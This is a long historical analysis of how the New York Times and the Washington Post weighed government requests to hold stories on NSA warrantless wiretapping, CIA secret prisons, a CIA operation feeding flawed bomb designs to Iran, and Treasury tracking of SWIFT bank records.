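Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after learning that intelligence agencies had eavesdropped on Vietnam War protesters and civil rights activists. Under the act, the government needs a warrant from a special court, which sits in secret, before it wiretaps people in the United States for intelligence purposes. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target may be an agent of a foreign power, a term that covers terrorist groups. The court approved 1,754 warrants in 2004 and had refused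 very few over the years. It could also give emergency approval within hours, but officials said that they sometimes had to move faster, or to start monitoring large batches of numbers at once. Their lawyers argued that the president could authorise wiretaps without the court's approval under his wartime powers and the resolution in which Congress had authorised war on al-Qaeda.

Some of the government's own lawyers disagreed. Jack Goldsmith took over the Justice Department's office of legal counsel in 2003 and concluded that the bulk collection of e-mail records was illegal. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, agreed in March 2004 to demand changes, then fell seriously ill, which left his deputy, James Comey, in charge. Comey refused to sign the renewal. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and Andrew Card, the chief of staff, took the papers to Ashcroft's hospital bed, but he also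 refused. Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's signature instead of Ashcroft's. Comey, Goldsmith, the FBI director Robert Mueller and many others prepared to resign, and Bush gave way. The government stopped the e-mail collection, and by the autumn had restarted it with the approval of the secret court's chief judge.

### How the reporters got the story

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who prepared applications to the secret court, noticed that his files contained information from warrantless wiretaps. A supervisor told him she assumed the work was illegal and did not want to ask questions. He asked a Senate aide, who would tell him nothing, and then called Lichtblau, who covered the Justice Department, from a pay phone in a Washington subway station. HuffPost dates the call to the spring of 2004, while a chronology by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,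 puts it in the summer. Tamm did not know exactly what the programme was, but he could say that very few people understood it and that experienced lawyers thought it illegal. Lichtblau would not confirm to Kirk and Wiser that Tamm was a source.

Risen, who covered the CIA, had been hearing about the same thing from his own sources. In his essay for The Intercept, he describes a source who hinted for months at the biggest secret they had ever heard, then explained it in about ten minutes at the front door as Risen was leaving. Another source confirmed it and added that the NSA had tapped the giant switches that route telephone and internet traffic in and out of the country. Risen and Lichtblau, who sat next to each other in the Washington bureau, compared notes and began to work together.

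Risen then called the NSA's press officer and said he had to speak to Hayden at once about something he could not describe. To his surprise, Hayden came on the line, and Risen read him the opening paragraphs of the draft. Hayden gasped, said that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective, and hung up.

### The first decision, before the election

Within days Hayden asked Philip Taubman, the Times's Washington bureau chief, not to run the story. Taubman had granted him a similar request that spring, when Risen learned that the Iraqi politician Ahmad Chalabi had told Iran the NSA had broken its codes. Hayden had argued that the Iranians might not have believed Chalabi, since they were still using the same systems. The Times held that story until the CIA called to say somebody else had it. Risen believed Hayden had only wanted to spare the White House embarrassment over Chalabi,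 whom it had once favoured.

Taubman and Risen went to see John McLaughlin, the acting CIA director, who would not admit that the NSA programme existed. He said that if the United States had such a programme, newspapers should not write about it. Taubman asked him to warn the Times if another organisation picked up the story. Hayden wrote in a 2016 memoir that officials found Taubman thoughtful and Risen combative, and that the government therefore became "pretty forthcoming" with Taubman.

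A week or two before the presidential election of 2 November, the Washington team met Bill Keller, the executive editor, and Jill Abramson, the managing editor, in New York. Risen, Lichtblau and Rebecca Corbett, who edited the bureau's investigations, argued for publishing. Keller doubted their sources' view that the programme was illegal. Risen, running out of arguments, said that an important source might go elsewhere if the Times did not publish before the election. That turned Keller further against publishing. He wondered aloud whether the source had a political agenda, and he later told Risen that Risen's comment had "set off alarm bells". Risen pointed out that holding the story would affect the election too, but Keller decided to hold it.

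### The second decision, in December 2004

After Bush won re-election, the editors let the reporters resume work on the story, and officials stopped speaking in hypotheticals. Comey and Gonzales met Taubman and the two reporters at the Justice Department. Comey admitted to some qualms about the programme but insisted that it was too important to disclose. He did not mention that he had nearly resigned over it. EFF found that the FBI had written a report on the programme's value in early October and a memorandum on its leads in late November. It suspects that officials drew on such documents when they briefed the Times.

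In November Hayden invited Taubman, but not Risen or Lichtblau, to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade. Hayden, his general counsel and several aides described plots they said the programme had foiled and safeguards they said kept it legal. Taubman had doubts, and repeatedly asked Hayden why he did not bring in an outside panel to review the programme. But he came away believing that publication might endanger American lives. He had agreed not to repeat the technical details, so he could only promise the reporters that he would tell them if he saw a mistake in their draft.

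This arrangement made it hard for the Times to test what Hayden had said. Taubman had the government's evidence but no access to the reporters' sources, and the reporters, who could have checked the evidence with those sources, were not allowed to hear it. The visit strongly supports Keller's view that reporters should attend such meetings.

Taubman also wanted to hear from the few congressional leaders who knew about the programme. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told him her colleagues in both parties strongly supported it. In mid-December, after several closed-door meetings in his office, Taubman decided against running the rewritten story. Keller was not directly involved this time.

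Risen says that Taubman killed the story, while Taubman says that he and Keller left open the possibility of publishing it, which would make the decision a hold. Lichtblau told WNYC Studios that the hold was to last "more or less indefinitely". The distinction made little practical difference in early 2005 because Risen went on leave to write a book, Lichtblau's editors gave him other work, and nobody was reporting the story.

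### Risen's book

Lichtblau spent that spring covering the debate in Congress over renewing the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that had widened the government's surveillance powers. He found this so awkward that he suggested to Corbett that someone else take over. At a hearing in April, a senator asked Mueller and Gonzales whether the NSA could spy on the American people, and Mueller replied that "generally" it could not. After another hearing, Lichtblau asked Harman how she could call for tighter limits on the Patriot Act, given what she knew. She told him not to discuss it there because her aides did not know, and added that the Times had been right not to publish.

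Risen wrote a chapter about the programme for *State of War*, due out in January 2006, along with one on a CIA operation against Iran that the Times had also declined to publish. He expected the paper to fire him. In the late summer or early autumn of 2005 he e-mailed Abramson to say what he had done, and Taubman came to his desk within minutes. Taubman told him he was being insubordinate. Taubman believed that the reporters and the paper owned the story jointly, and that Risen had no right to publish it alone after the editors had decided to hold it.

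They argued for weeks. Risen proposed that the Times run the story when the book came out. Taubman replied that the paper would reconsider only if Risen first took the chapter out, so that it could decide without undue pressure. Risen believed that the pressure was the only reason the paper would reconsider. They agreed that he and Lichtblau could resume reporting and that the paper would reopen talks with the administration. If the editors again decided against publishing, Risen would remove the chapter. He accepted, though he knew it was too late to change the book and had no intention of doing so. He had also approached another national news organisation about a job, offering to bring a major story. A senior editor there told him that it would never run a story if the White House objected on national security grounds.

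### The White House meetings

On 30 November 2005 Keller, Taubman and Lichtblau went to the White House to meet Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Harriet Miers, the White House counsel. Hayden, who had become Negroponte's deputy, led the discussion. Lichtblau wrote afterwards that the message was clear that the Times would share the blame if it published and terrorists struck again.

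By now Keller was ready to publish, and the president asked to see the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr. On 5 December Sulzberger, Keller and Taubman met Bush in the Oval Office. Aides had brought them in by a roundabout route so that nobody would recognise them. Bush spoke for four or five minutes about why the programme mattered. Hayden then described the programme for more than twenty minutes and gave examples of plots. When he mentioned a plan to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with a blowtorch, Sulzberger thought he saw Bush smile faintly and smiled too, and Hayden snapped at him that it was not funny.

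Keller recalled in Frontline's 2007 interviews, *The New York Times' NSA wiretapping story*, that Bush called the programme part of the nation's "crown jewels". According to Keller, Bush added that if there was another attack and Congress demanded an explanation, the Times should be sitting beside him at the table. The phrase "blood on your hands", often attributed to Bush, is Keller's paraphrase of this warning.

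Sulzberger told Greenway that he had gone in with an open mind and found the examples "stunningly unconvincing". He sympathised with officials whose job was to imagine the worst, and was willing to leave out technical details. He wanted to hear more about whether the programme was legal, and asked to speak to three or four other people about it. By his account, nobody called back, even to say no. Hayden does not remember the request. As they left, Keller told Sulzberger that he had heard nothing to change his mind, and Sulzberger agreed.

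### Publication and the broken promise of notice

The White House then offered more meetings, and the editors thought it worth hearing officials out. As days passed, Risen, whose book was about a month from publication, e-mailed Abramson that the story had been "like a stone in my shoe". Then a source told Lichtblau that the White House had considered asking a court for an injunction, the kind of prior restraint the government had sought over the Pentagon Papers. Gonzales later confirmed to Kirk and Wiser that officials had debated this. The government would probably have lost, given the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling, but a judge could have blocked publication for days while the case went on.

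The Times finished the article on the afternoon of 15 December and posted it online that evening, before it appeared in the next morning's paper. It published early to make an injunction pointless, giving up much of its exclusive because most competitors could then match the story overnight.

Hayden was still bitter in 2012, when he told Greenway that the Times had promised to notify the White House when it was about to publish, but that Keller called Card only after the story had been online for a while. Risen writes that Keller called first and the story went up soon afterwards. In both accounts, officials did not have enough time to go to court, as the paper intended. The administration had considered seeking an injunction, which gave the editors a reason to shorten the notice that officials rely on in pre-publication consultation.

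### How the officials' arguments held up

Officials told the editors that the programme had stopped attacks. Their best-known example was the case of Iyman Faris, a lorry driver from Ohio. In 2003 he had admitted in court that he helped al-Qaeda with a plot to destroy the Brooklyn Bridge. Risen and Lichtblau's article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes site, included both this case and a planned bombing of British pubs and train stations. But according to EFF, the Times reported a month later that FBI officials doubted how much the programme had contributed to the Faris case.

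The most thorough test of the claim came in July 2009 with the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, which Congress had ordered from the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community. They found that the programme had helped in some FBI investigations but played a "limited role" in the bureau's counterterrorism work overall, according to a summary posted by the Office of Speaker Pelosi. Most of the intelligence officials they interviewed had difficulty naming specific successes to which it had contributed. WBUR (2009) adds that most of the leads it produced had no connection to terrorism, although FBI agents thought they were worth checking in case one proved useful. EFF notes that administration officials still considered the programme useful. It may well have helped, but Taubman and Keller had heard a far stronger claim than officials could support in 2009. Parts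 of the report stayed secret until the Times sued for them, as DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, acknowledged when releasing a fuller version.

Officials also said that publication would expose the NSA's methods and lead terrorists to stop using their telephones. Risen answered that terrorists already knew the United States listened to them, and that the only real secret he had revealed was that it did so without warrants. John Hinderaker, a lawyer and conservative blogger, told Frontline that journalists could not present the programme as a great secret on the front page and then say that terrorists already knew about it. McLaughlin said that terrorists knew the NSA monitored them but not how good it was, and that they learned from the article that American legal rules no longer protected them as they had protected the September 2001 hijackers. This may have mattered to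 a plotter who counted on the courts to slow the NSA down, although the surveillance court almost never refused a request and so would not have slowed it much.

Nobody has shown publicly that the article changed what terrorists did. McLaughlin, who had left the government by then, argued from general experience that terrorists tighten their security after such disclosures. Edwin Meese, a former attorney general, said they had changed their procedures but would not name his sources. Sulzberger thought later history suggested no harm. Hayden pointed out that you cannot count the calls you did not intercept, but this also means he can't demonstrate harm. Several officials objected more to a later Times article about the telephone switches than to the first one.

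The most misleading claim was that everyone agreed the programme was lawful. Lichtblau called it probably the administration's most disingenuous argument, and the hospital confrontation, once it came to light, showed that it was plainly untrue. Hayden's defence is that the Justice Department had consistently approved the elements that the Times made public, and according to the documentary, Goldsmith did object mainly to the collection of e-mail records, which the first article did not describe. The department's leaders may therefore not have rebelled against the eavesdropping itself, but that doesn't excuse telling editors that there had been no doubts, when an official who had nearly resigned attended one of the meetings. Harman's assurance of support from both parties was also incomplete, because Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had written to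 Cheney in 2003 to express his concerns.

The courts never settled whether the programme was legal. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had wiretapped them. Congress largely legalised the practice in 2008.

According to Risen, officials also misdescribed the programme to Keller and Taubman, telling them that the NSA collected only metadata and did not listen to calls or read e-mails without a warrant. Keller told Risen that he began to change his mind about publishing when he realised that the administration had been disingenuous. After publication, Bush and Hayden instead told the public about targeted eavesdropping on people with links to al-Qaeda and left out the bulk collection.

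The editors could not test the warning that they would be blamed for an attack, because it did not predict one. Officials could have given the same warning about any counterterrorism story, however small the danger. Addington had also used it inside the government, telling Goldsmith that the blood of 100,000 people would be on his head if he withdrew his legal approval and an attack followed. Keller said that anyone would feel goosebumps hearing such a warning from a president, and that may have been its purpose.

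### Why the Times waited, and why it stopped waiting

The participants still disagree about whether the story was ready in 2004. Lichtblau told Greenway that all the important elements were there and that the administration had actively misled Keller and Taubman. Risen thought the paper should have published then, and that officials were worried partly about their own prosecution. Taubman said the draft had gaps and the reporters had not yet learned how fierce the dissent inside the government was. Lichtblau partly concedes this. He told WNYC that the resistance was hard to prove in 2004 and became "crystal clear" only in the 2005 reporting. Corbett, who opposed the hold, regrets that the editors were judging a draft rather than a polished article.

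But gaps in the reporting can't explain why the paper did nothing for most of 2005. Joseph Lelyveld, Keller's predecessor, sympathised with holding such a story just before an election but asked why it had not run early the next year. If the editors lacked evidence, they should have assigned people to find more. Corbett mentioned Risen's book leave, Lichtblau's other assignments and a "certain angst" about the decision.

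Keller's reasons had as much to do with trust. He told Risen that Taubman knew Hayden well and trusted him, and that when somebody gives you such access and says lives are at risk, you take him seriously. He also said that three years after September 2001 the paper was not immune to the country's trauma. Hayden thought Taubman was by far the most receptive of the three men who came to the Oval Office, and believed Taubman would not have published the story. Taubman agrees that he would have been willing to keep holding it even with Risen's book on the way. He had long-standing ties to Rice through Stanford University but, according to Boing Boing (2013), denied that they influenced what he called an agonising recommendation.

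Keller initially denied that the book had affected the timing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story*, published within days of the article, he said that The New York Times had run the story because it was fully reported and there was no good reason not to. One of two unnamed journalists who spoke to the Los Angeles Times called the book a very important consideration. Abramson says she told Keller the editors would "look like idiots" if they were still holding the story when the book came out. By 2012 Keller was telling Greenway that Risen had "put the issue back in play", though he described the reversal as a slow accumulation of factors. These included the administration's declining credibility and his own shift from seeing it as a story about intelligence methods to seeing it as a story about warrants.

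The editors almost certainly reopened the question that autumn because of the book, since nobody had been working on the story until then. The book didn't guarantee publication, as Taubman's position shows. The new reporting, including Lichtblau's discovery that some officials feared prosecution, gave Keller stronger grounds to publish. But without the book, it is hard to see who would have done that reporting, or when.

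### What the article left out

Risen and Lichtblau told readers that the Times had omitted some information that officials said could be useful to terrorists. The Times has never listed the omissions, and Greenway's interviews show only that they were technical and operational. Keller said at the time that the article exposed no methods or capabilities that were not already public. The article does not mention the bulk collection of telephone and e-mail records, which one of Risen's sources had described to him in 2004. It is unclear whether the editors left this out at the government's request or because the reporters could not yet confirm it.

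Lelyveld had advised Keller not to explain the hold at length, so that readers would focus on the wiretapping and not on the Times. Keller included one sentence, which said that after meeting officials the paper had "delayed publication for a year to conduct additional reporting". This followed the advice of the Aspen meetings to tell readers about dealings with the government, but the wording was misleading. The year counts from the decision of December 2004, but the paper had first decided to hold the story about seven weeks earlier, before the election. More seriously, the paper did no additional reporting for much of that year.

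Byron Calame, the Times's public editor, examined the paper's conduct on behalf of readers. He e-mailed 28 questions to Keller on 19 December, and when Keller declined to answer, he sent them to Sulzberger, who also declined. Calame reported this in a column on 1 January, which NewsBusters' *I'm With Byron* (2006) quotes. He called the paper's explanation "woefully inadequate". Columbia Journalism Review's *Calame Wants Answers, Bloggers Want More* (2006) also covered the dispute. Years later, Keller told Greenway that he had been trying to let readers know about the long delay, and that the election had not seemed as meaningful to him as to some "conspiracy-minded readers".

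### The 2004 election

In August 2006 Keller finally acknowledged to Calame that the Times had decided to hold the story on the "eve" of the election, which Salon's *What the Times knew, and when it knew it* (2006) reported with some scorn. According to Calame's account, quoted in emptywheel's *The Gray Lady's Gray Area*, Keller thought that publishing a fresh draft days before the vote raised a question of fairness. Calame agreed that candidates deserve several days to respond to a damaging article. Six months later Keller told Frontline that the decision had "nothing to do with the elections". That is hard to believe if fairness to a candidate was one of the considerations, and if a source's wish to publish before the vote had caused alarm. As evidence, Keller said that the Times had published a damaging story about unguarded explosives in Iraq about a week before the vote, and that if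 the election had been the reason for the delay, the wiretapping story would have run soon after the election.

The Times editors had a draft before the 2004 election but did not publish it, so Americans voted without information that many would have considered important. In April 2004, Bush had told an audience in Buffalo that whenever the government talked about chasing down terrorists, it was talking about getting a court order first. The Times had evidence before the election that this was false.

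Nobody can say whether the story would have changed the election result. Keller thought it might even have helped Bush, since Americans still supported his efforts against terrorism. James Goodale, a First Amendment lawyer who defended the article, cited polls in which slightly more than half of the public accepted eavesdropping on people talking to terrorists. Brendan Nyhan argued in December 2005 that the story was far more likely to become a scandal then than a year earlier, because Democrats had become less afraid to challenge Bush on terrorism. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said too little was known about the programme to tell, though she thought the paper owed voters all the information it could safely give them. There is no good evidence that the editors meant to help Bush. Even the two journalists who criticised the delay in comments to the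 Los Angeles Times thought it had been in good faith.

### Afterwards

The article appeared on the day the Senate was due to vote on the Patriot Act, and senators forced a delay. Bush confirmed that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants and called the leak shameful. The FBI looked for the reporters' sources, and in 2007 agents searched the homes of three former NSA employees, a former congressional aide and Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive. Risen says he did not know the aide or the three former employees. Tamm resigned from the Justice Department, which never charged him. The government did not prosecute the Times either, and Hayden told Greenway only that the overall judgment had been not to go in that direction.

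Risen and Lichtblau won a Pulitzer Prize in 2006. Risen, who for months had expected to lose his job for insubordination, told the newsroom in a short speech that Keller and Sulzberger knew how tough it had been. He still credits the editors with publishing the story and says other papers might never have done so.

The hold later lost the Times a bigger story. Edward Snowden cited it as a reason for taking his NSA documents elsewhere in 2013, and Dean Baquet, by then the executive editor, told WGBH (2014) that losing the Snowden story was "really painful". Taubman said after Snowden's disclosures that he would have decided differently had he known that the reporters were "tugging on a thread that led to a whole tapestry". Keller told Risen that he was comfortable with the decisions both to hold the story and to publish it.

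## CIA prisons, an operation against Iran and bank records, 2002 to 2006

Before the New York Times held James Risen's wiretapping story in 2004, it had dropped two of his other stories at the government's request, one about a CIA prison in Thailand and the other about a CIA operation against Iran's nuclear programme. In 2005 officials got only part of what they wanted from the Washington Post, which described secret prisons in Eastern Europe without naming the countries. In 2006 they failed to stop the Times from revealing that the Treasury was searching international bank records.

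### The prison in Thailand

In March 2002 Pakistani forces working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, whose importance in al-Qaeda the agency greatly overestimated. CIA officers wanted to question him out of reach of American courts and without declaring him to the Red Cross. Within four days they chose Thailand. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on CIA detention describes the decision but blacks out the country's name and calls the prison Detention Site Green. CIA planners had warned at the start that they could not guarantee security and that nobody knew what would happen if the prisoner's location became known.

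In April the CIA's station in Thailand tried to list the local officers who knew where Abu Zubaydah was, and came up with eight people and "doubtless many others". By the end of that month a media organisation also knew, and the agency explained to it the "security implications" of disclosing his location. Meanwhile the Thai officials who had agreed to the prison lost their posts. Their successors ordered the CIA to close it within three weeks, and changed their minds only after the station chief lobbied them.

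Risen telephoned the CIA for comment in late 2002. In response, according to the committee, senior CIA officials and Vice President Dick Cheney urged the newspaper not to publish. The committee did not name the paper, but the Washington Post identified it as the Times in its December 2014 article on the report, *Rise and fall of CIA's overseas prisons traced in Senate report* (archived by News Sniffer). The Times dropped the story. Risen writes in The Intercept that he disagreed because he thought the White House was trying to hide that the CIA had begun to set up secret prisons. He reported the information a year later.

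The CIA closed the prison in December 2002, even though the Times had withheld its story. The committee found that the newspaper's knowledge of the location, combined with the earlier press interest, had led to the decision. An intelligence agency has to plan for what reporters might do next, because it can't know whether the editor will change his mind or whether the reporter's sources are also talking to somebody else.

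The dates are slightly uncertain. Dana Priest of the Washington Post wrote in 2005 that Thai officials had insisted on closing the prison after published reports revealed it in June 2003. The committee's version is stronger because it worked from the CIA's own cables. The committee also rejected the CIA's claim that foreign partners had pulled back only because of leaks, since the quarrel with Thai officials had nothing to do with publicity.

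Killing the story helped the CIA keep the wider policy secret for a while. The agency moved Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner to Poland and kept opening prisons elsewhere. In August 2002 its interrogators in Thailand had shut Abu Zubaydah in a coffin-sized box for hundreds of hours and waterboarded him until he stopped responding, then recommended their methods as a template. The CIA used some or all of those methods on 38 more prisoners. Risen describes a story about the existence of the prison, so the editors probably knew nothing about how prisoners were treated there. But they knew that the CIA was holding people in secret, and a story in November 2002 would have let Congress and the public ask about it up to a year sooner. The committee found that the CIA eventually held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet the legal standard for detention that the president had set.

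### Priest's article on the "black sites"

Priest (2005) reported on 2 November that the CIA had been hiding and interrogating some of its most important captives at a Soviet-era compound in Eastern Europe. The compound was part of a network that had at various times included sites in eight countries. More than 100 suspects had entered the network, and about 30 of them were in prisons the CIA ran itself. The White House had allowed the agency to brief only the chairmen and vice chairmen of the two intelligence committees, and only in general terms. A month before the article, Cheney and the CIA director, Porter Goss, had asked Congress to exempt CIA employees from a bill banning cruel treatment of prisoners.

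When Priest took her findings to the CIA, its press office asked her to come in for a meeting. Siegal, who interviewed her a year later, reports that the agency asked for surprisingly little. The editors realised that the agency had made what Priest called "a huge decision" not to object to the story as a whole. They pressed officials for their most detailed argument against printing particular facts. President Bush then invited Leonard Downie, the Post's executive editor, to the White House, where he met the president and members of the national security team.

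Downie refused to consider whether the story would embarrass foreign governments. He did consider whether terrorists might attack a country once they knew it had hosted a prison, and whether a country might stop helping the United States against terrorism in other ways. Officials would not tell the Post what this other help was, though Priest knew about some of it from her own sources. She had learned more about counterterrorism projects than she thought wise to print, and had hoped the CIA would ask her to leave some of it out.

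The Post published the story and named Thailand and Afghanistan, but omitted the names of the Eastern European countries. It told readers that senior American officials had requested the omission and gave both of their reasons, as the Aspen participants had recommended two years earlier. Downie told Smolkin that the story had achieved its purpose without the names. ABC News, which was working on the same subject, also agreed not to name countries where operations were continuing. Even Robert Deitz, the CIA official who was scornful of editors, said on a panel with Priest in December 2006 that her way of consulting the agency sounded responsible.

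Bush may not have known the names he was asking Downie to withhold. Under White House policy, the CIA did not tell the president or vice president where it put its prisons after the one in Thailand, so that they could not disclose the locations by accident, though the policy may have changed by 2005.

### What leaving out the countries achieved

The omission did not keep the prison in Romania open. The Romanian government evidently felt exposed even without being named, and within hours of the Post's story it demanded that the CIA close the prison.

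The countries' names did not stay secret for long. Priest had described a Soviet-era compound in an Eastern European democracy, which left few candidates. Within a week, the campaign group Human Rights Watch had pointed to Poland and Romania, using flight records of CIA aircraft. When the Senate committee published its report with the names blacked out, The Intercept (2014) could already list Lithuania, Romania and Poland from earlier work by campaigners, European investigators, journalists and former prisoners.

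Downie weighed two harms, terrorist attacks on the host countries and damage to cooperation with foreign governments. Nobody has publicly traced an attack on Poland, Romania or Lithuania to the prisons. The evidence on cooperation is mixed. Priest's sources told her that joint counterterrorism work with Thailand had been "lukewarm" since the exposure of the prison there, and the Senate committee described repeated ruptures with host governments, some of them over press reports. But Priest told Poynter (2017) that the government always claims such disclosures obstruct intelligence sharing, and that in her experience this was "simply not true". In 2006 she had made a narrower complaint in televised remarks that PBS NewsHour replayed, saying that officials who predicted damage had never given her paper any proof. Both statements are compatible with the Thai case if a partner can be angry about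 a prison and still pass on tips.

Officials were right that publicity would force the CIA to give up its prisons, but the country may not have lost much as a result. In early 2005, a CIA officer in Romania was already complaining that some prisoners there had no more useful intelligence to give. Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006 and moved the remaining prisoners to Guantanamo Bay.

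A harder question is whom the omission protected. Priest said that the Post decided to publish partly because the prisons were illegal under the laws of the host countries. But only the people of those countries could enforce those laws, and the Post had left out the names they needed to do so. Keller and Baquet later defended the omission in their joint Los Angeles Times article by saying that American readers did not need the names, which was true, but Poles and Romanians did need them. Priest had also reported that confirming the prisons could expose the U.S. government to lawsuits, particularly in foreign courts, a motive for secrecy that officials did not mention when they asked for the omission. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland over the prison on its territory.

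Editors have applied different tests when deciding whether to withhold information. Christopher Isham of ABC said that it would have been a different matter if the operations had been illegal under American law. In 2017 the Post's national editor, Scott Wilson, told Poynter that the paper might refuse to withhold information about something illegal under American or international law. That is a stricter test than Downie had applied, and under it the Post might well have refused to withhold the names of the countries.

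### Flawed bomb designs for Iran

In the spring of 2003 Risen confirmed a story about a CIA operation that the agency later acknowledged in court. By his account, the CIA obtained Russian blueprints for part of a nuclear weapon from a defector and had American scientists build flaws into them. It then recruited another Russian to offer the altered blueprints to Iran, hoping that Iranian engineers would waste years on a bomb that did not work. The Russian found the flaws obvious and feared that the Iranians would blame him. When he left the papers at an Iranian mission in Vienna, he enclosed a letter warning that the designs had problems. Several CIA officials thought the operation had failed. Risen came to believe that it might have helped Iran, since a competent engineer who knew to look for the errors could correct them and use the rest of the design.

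After Risen asked the CIA's press office for comment, the White House telephoned Jill Abramson, then the Washington bureau chief, to demand a meeting. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, and George Tenet, the CIA director, received the two journalists in Rice's office. Risen remembers the meeting as being in May, but Steve Coll, writing in The New York Review of Books, dates it to 30 April from a Justice Department court filing, which is probably more reliable than memory.

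Rice went much further than officials usually do, telling Risen to forget the story, destroy his notes and never make another telephone call about it. According to the filing, she and Tenet argued that publication would compromise national security and endanger the life of a particular recruit. The meeting took place six weeks after the invasion of Iraq, and Risen recalls Rice saying that critics attacked the administration for going to war over weapons of mass destruction, and that this operation was an alternative to war. Risen also questioned Tenet, who confirmed the story, added some details and disputed only the claim that the CIA had mismanaged the operation.

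The danger to the recruit was the kind of specific argument against publishing that editors say they respect. The Iranians had the Russian's letter, so they already knew that the designs were faulty. But they did not necessarily know that the CIA had sent the designs, and a newspaper story could have led them to look for the man who brought the envelope. The public, however, had an interest in knowing that its government might have given Iran useful nuclear designs. The Times could perhaps have served both interests by leaving out whatever might identify the recruit. Risen's account mentions no attempt to work out such a version.

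It isn't clear that anyone at the Times weighed these arguments properly in 2003. Just after the meeting, the paper discovered that one of its reporters, Jayson Blair, had invented and plagiarised stories, and the executive editor, Howell Raines, was soon struggling to keep his job. Abramson says she took the Iran story to Raines and his deputy, Gerald Boyd, and got "a swift no". Rice had offered to speak to them on a secure telephone line in Manhattan, but they never accepted and Abramson did not press them to. Raines says nobody told him about the meeting and he does not recall being involved with the story. Boyd died in 2006. Joseph Lelyveld, who ran the paper for a few weeks after Raines left, did not have time to deal with the story. Keller took over that summer, discussed it with Risen and Abramson, and decided not to publish. Risen spent the next year trying to change his mind.

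The Iran story came out in January 2006 in Risen's book *State of War*. The Times had fought him for weeks over the chapter on wiretapping, but its editors hardly mentioned the Iran chapter, even though they had killed that story because a man's life was supposedly at risk. They did not run it in the paper even after the book came out. Abramson has since said she regrets the decision and wishes she had pushed harder.

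### What the Sterling case revealed about the talks

The Justice Department began looking for Risen's sources after the book appeared. In 2010 a grand jury indicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer whom Risen had once profiled in the Times, under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors demanded that Risen testify about his sources. Judge Leonie Brinkema quashed the subpoena in 2011, holding that the government could make its case without him. An appeals court reversed her in 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Risen said he would go to jail rather than testify. In January 2015, after a hearing at which he said very little, the department gave up on calling him. A jury convicted Sterling later that month.

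The prosecution put a confidential negotiation between a newspaper and the White House into the court record. The department's filing gives the date of the meeting, the names of those present and the warning about the recruit. Rice testified at the trial, and prosecutors entered into evidence a copy of the "talking points" she had prepared for the meeting. Risen says he does not remember her saying many of them. The document therefore shows what officials intended to argue, which may not be what the journalists heard. Other accounts of such talks deserve the same caution when they rest on one side's notes, as Michael Hayden's description of Risen in the wiretapping talks does.

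The case also showed that a reporter who consults the government in good faith before publication may help it find his source, a risk editors rarely mention. When a reporter asks an agency to comment on a secret, the agency learns that he has it and roughly when he got it. Prosecutors in Sterling's case could show that Risen knew about the operation by April 2003, so they could look for a leak before that date. They argued that Risen was an eyewitness to a felony, because a source had allegedly committed the crime by talking to him. Coll thought this came close to treating ordinary reporting as part of a conspiracy.

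### The bank records

SWIFT, a consortium based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks around the world use to arrange transfers. In 2006 it handled more than 11 million transactions a day, worth about $6 trillion. After September 2001 the Treasury began to demand SWIFT's records with administrative subpoenas, which officials issue without going to a judge, and the CIA searched them. Stuart Levey, the Treasury under secretary responsible, described the safeguards in his *Statement of Under Secretary Stuart Levey on the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. An analyst had to connect each search to a terrorism investigation. SWIFT's own auditors could watch a search as it happened and stop it, and auditors reviewed a record of every search afterwards.

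Lichtblau and Risen learned of the programme in 2006. The Treasury said its talks with the New York Times lasted two months. The Los Angeles Times heard about the programme only on 13 June, from a source who wrongly thought the FBI was running it and said the New York Times was already working on the story. Doyle McManus, the Los Angeles Times' Washington bureau chief, said in Fox News' *Snow* (June 2006) that Treasury officials spent 90 minutes with his reporters on 22 June urging the paper not to publish. Both papers and the Wall Street Journal posted their stories that evening. Levey agreed to discuss the programme with the New York Times after the editors refused to hold the story, according to an Associated Press report reposted as Newswatch's *US criticizes media on terror funds* (2006).

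### Who asked the Times not to publish

Siegal writes that Bush asked the editors to suppress the SWIFT story in an Oval Office meeting, but this is almost certainly a mistake. In an interview published months after the story, Keller told Smolkin that the December 2005 meeting about wiretapping was the only time in his experience that a president had personally asked the Times not to publish something. His long letter to readers, *Letter from Bill Keller on the Times's banking records report* (2006), mentions weeks of discussion with officials but no meeting with Bush.

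The Treasury secretary, John Snow, also had every reason to mention such a meeting if it had taken place. After Keller wrote that officials had argued one of their points half-heartedly, Snow replied in an angry open letter, reprinted in FedSmith's *Letter to New York Times from Treasury Secretary* (2006), that listed the appeals officials and others had made. Snow had invited Keller to his office to talk him out of publishing, and Levey had met the reporters and senior editors. Tom Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, had visited or telephoned the paper's leaders. Snow did not mention the president. An interview with Keller quoted by Independent Women (2006), a conservative group that criticised him, also mentions a call from John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and an appeal from John Murtha, a Democratic congressman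 who opposed the war in Iraq. Siegal probably confused the SWIFT talks with the wiretapping talks six months earlier.

### Whether the story was worth publishing

The case for publishing the bank records story was weaker than for the prisons or the wiretapping. Keller conceded that the Times had found no serious abuses of privacy, and that a reasonable person who learned of the programme might applaud it. Steven Aftergood, who had long campaigned against government secrecy, told Smolkin that this decision was harder than the others because nobody had alleged misconduct and the programme was arguably one of the smarter measures against terrorism. James Woolsey, the former CIA director, saw no point in telling terrorists how the government tracked their money. Marvin Kalb, a former broadcaster then at Harvard, would have published, but called it a "52-48" decision.

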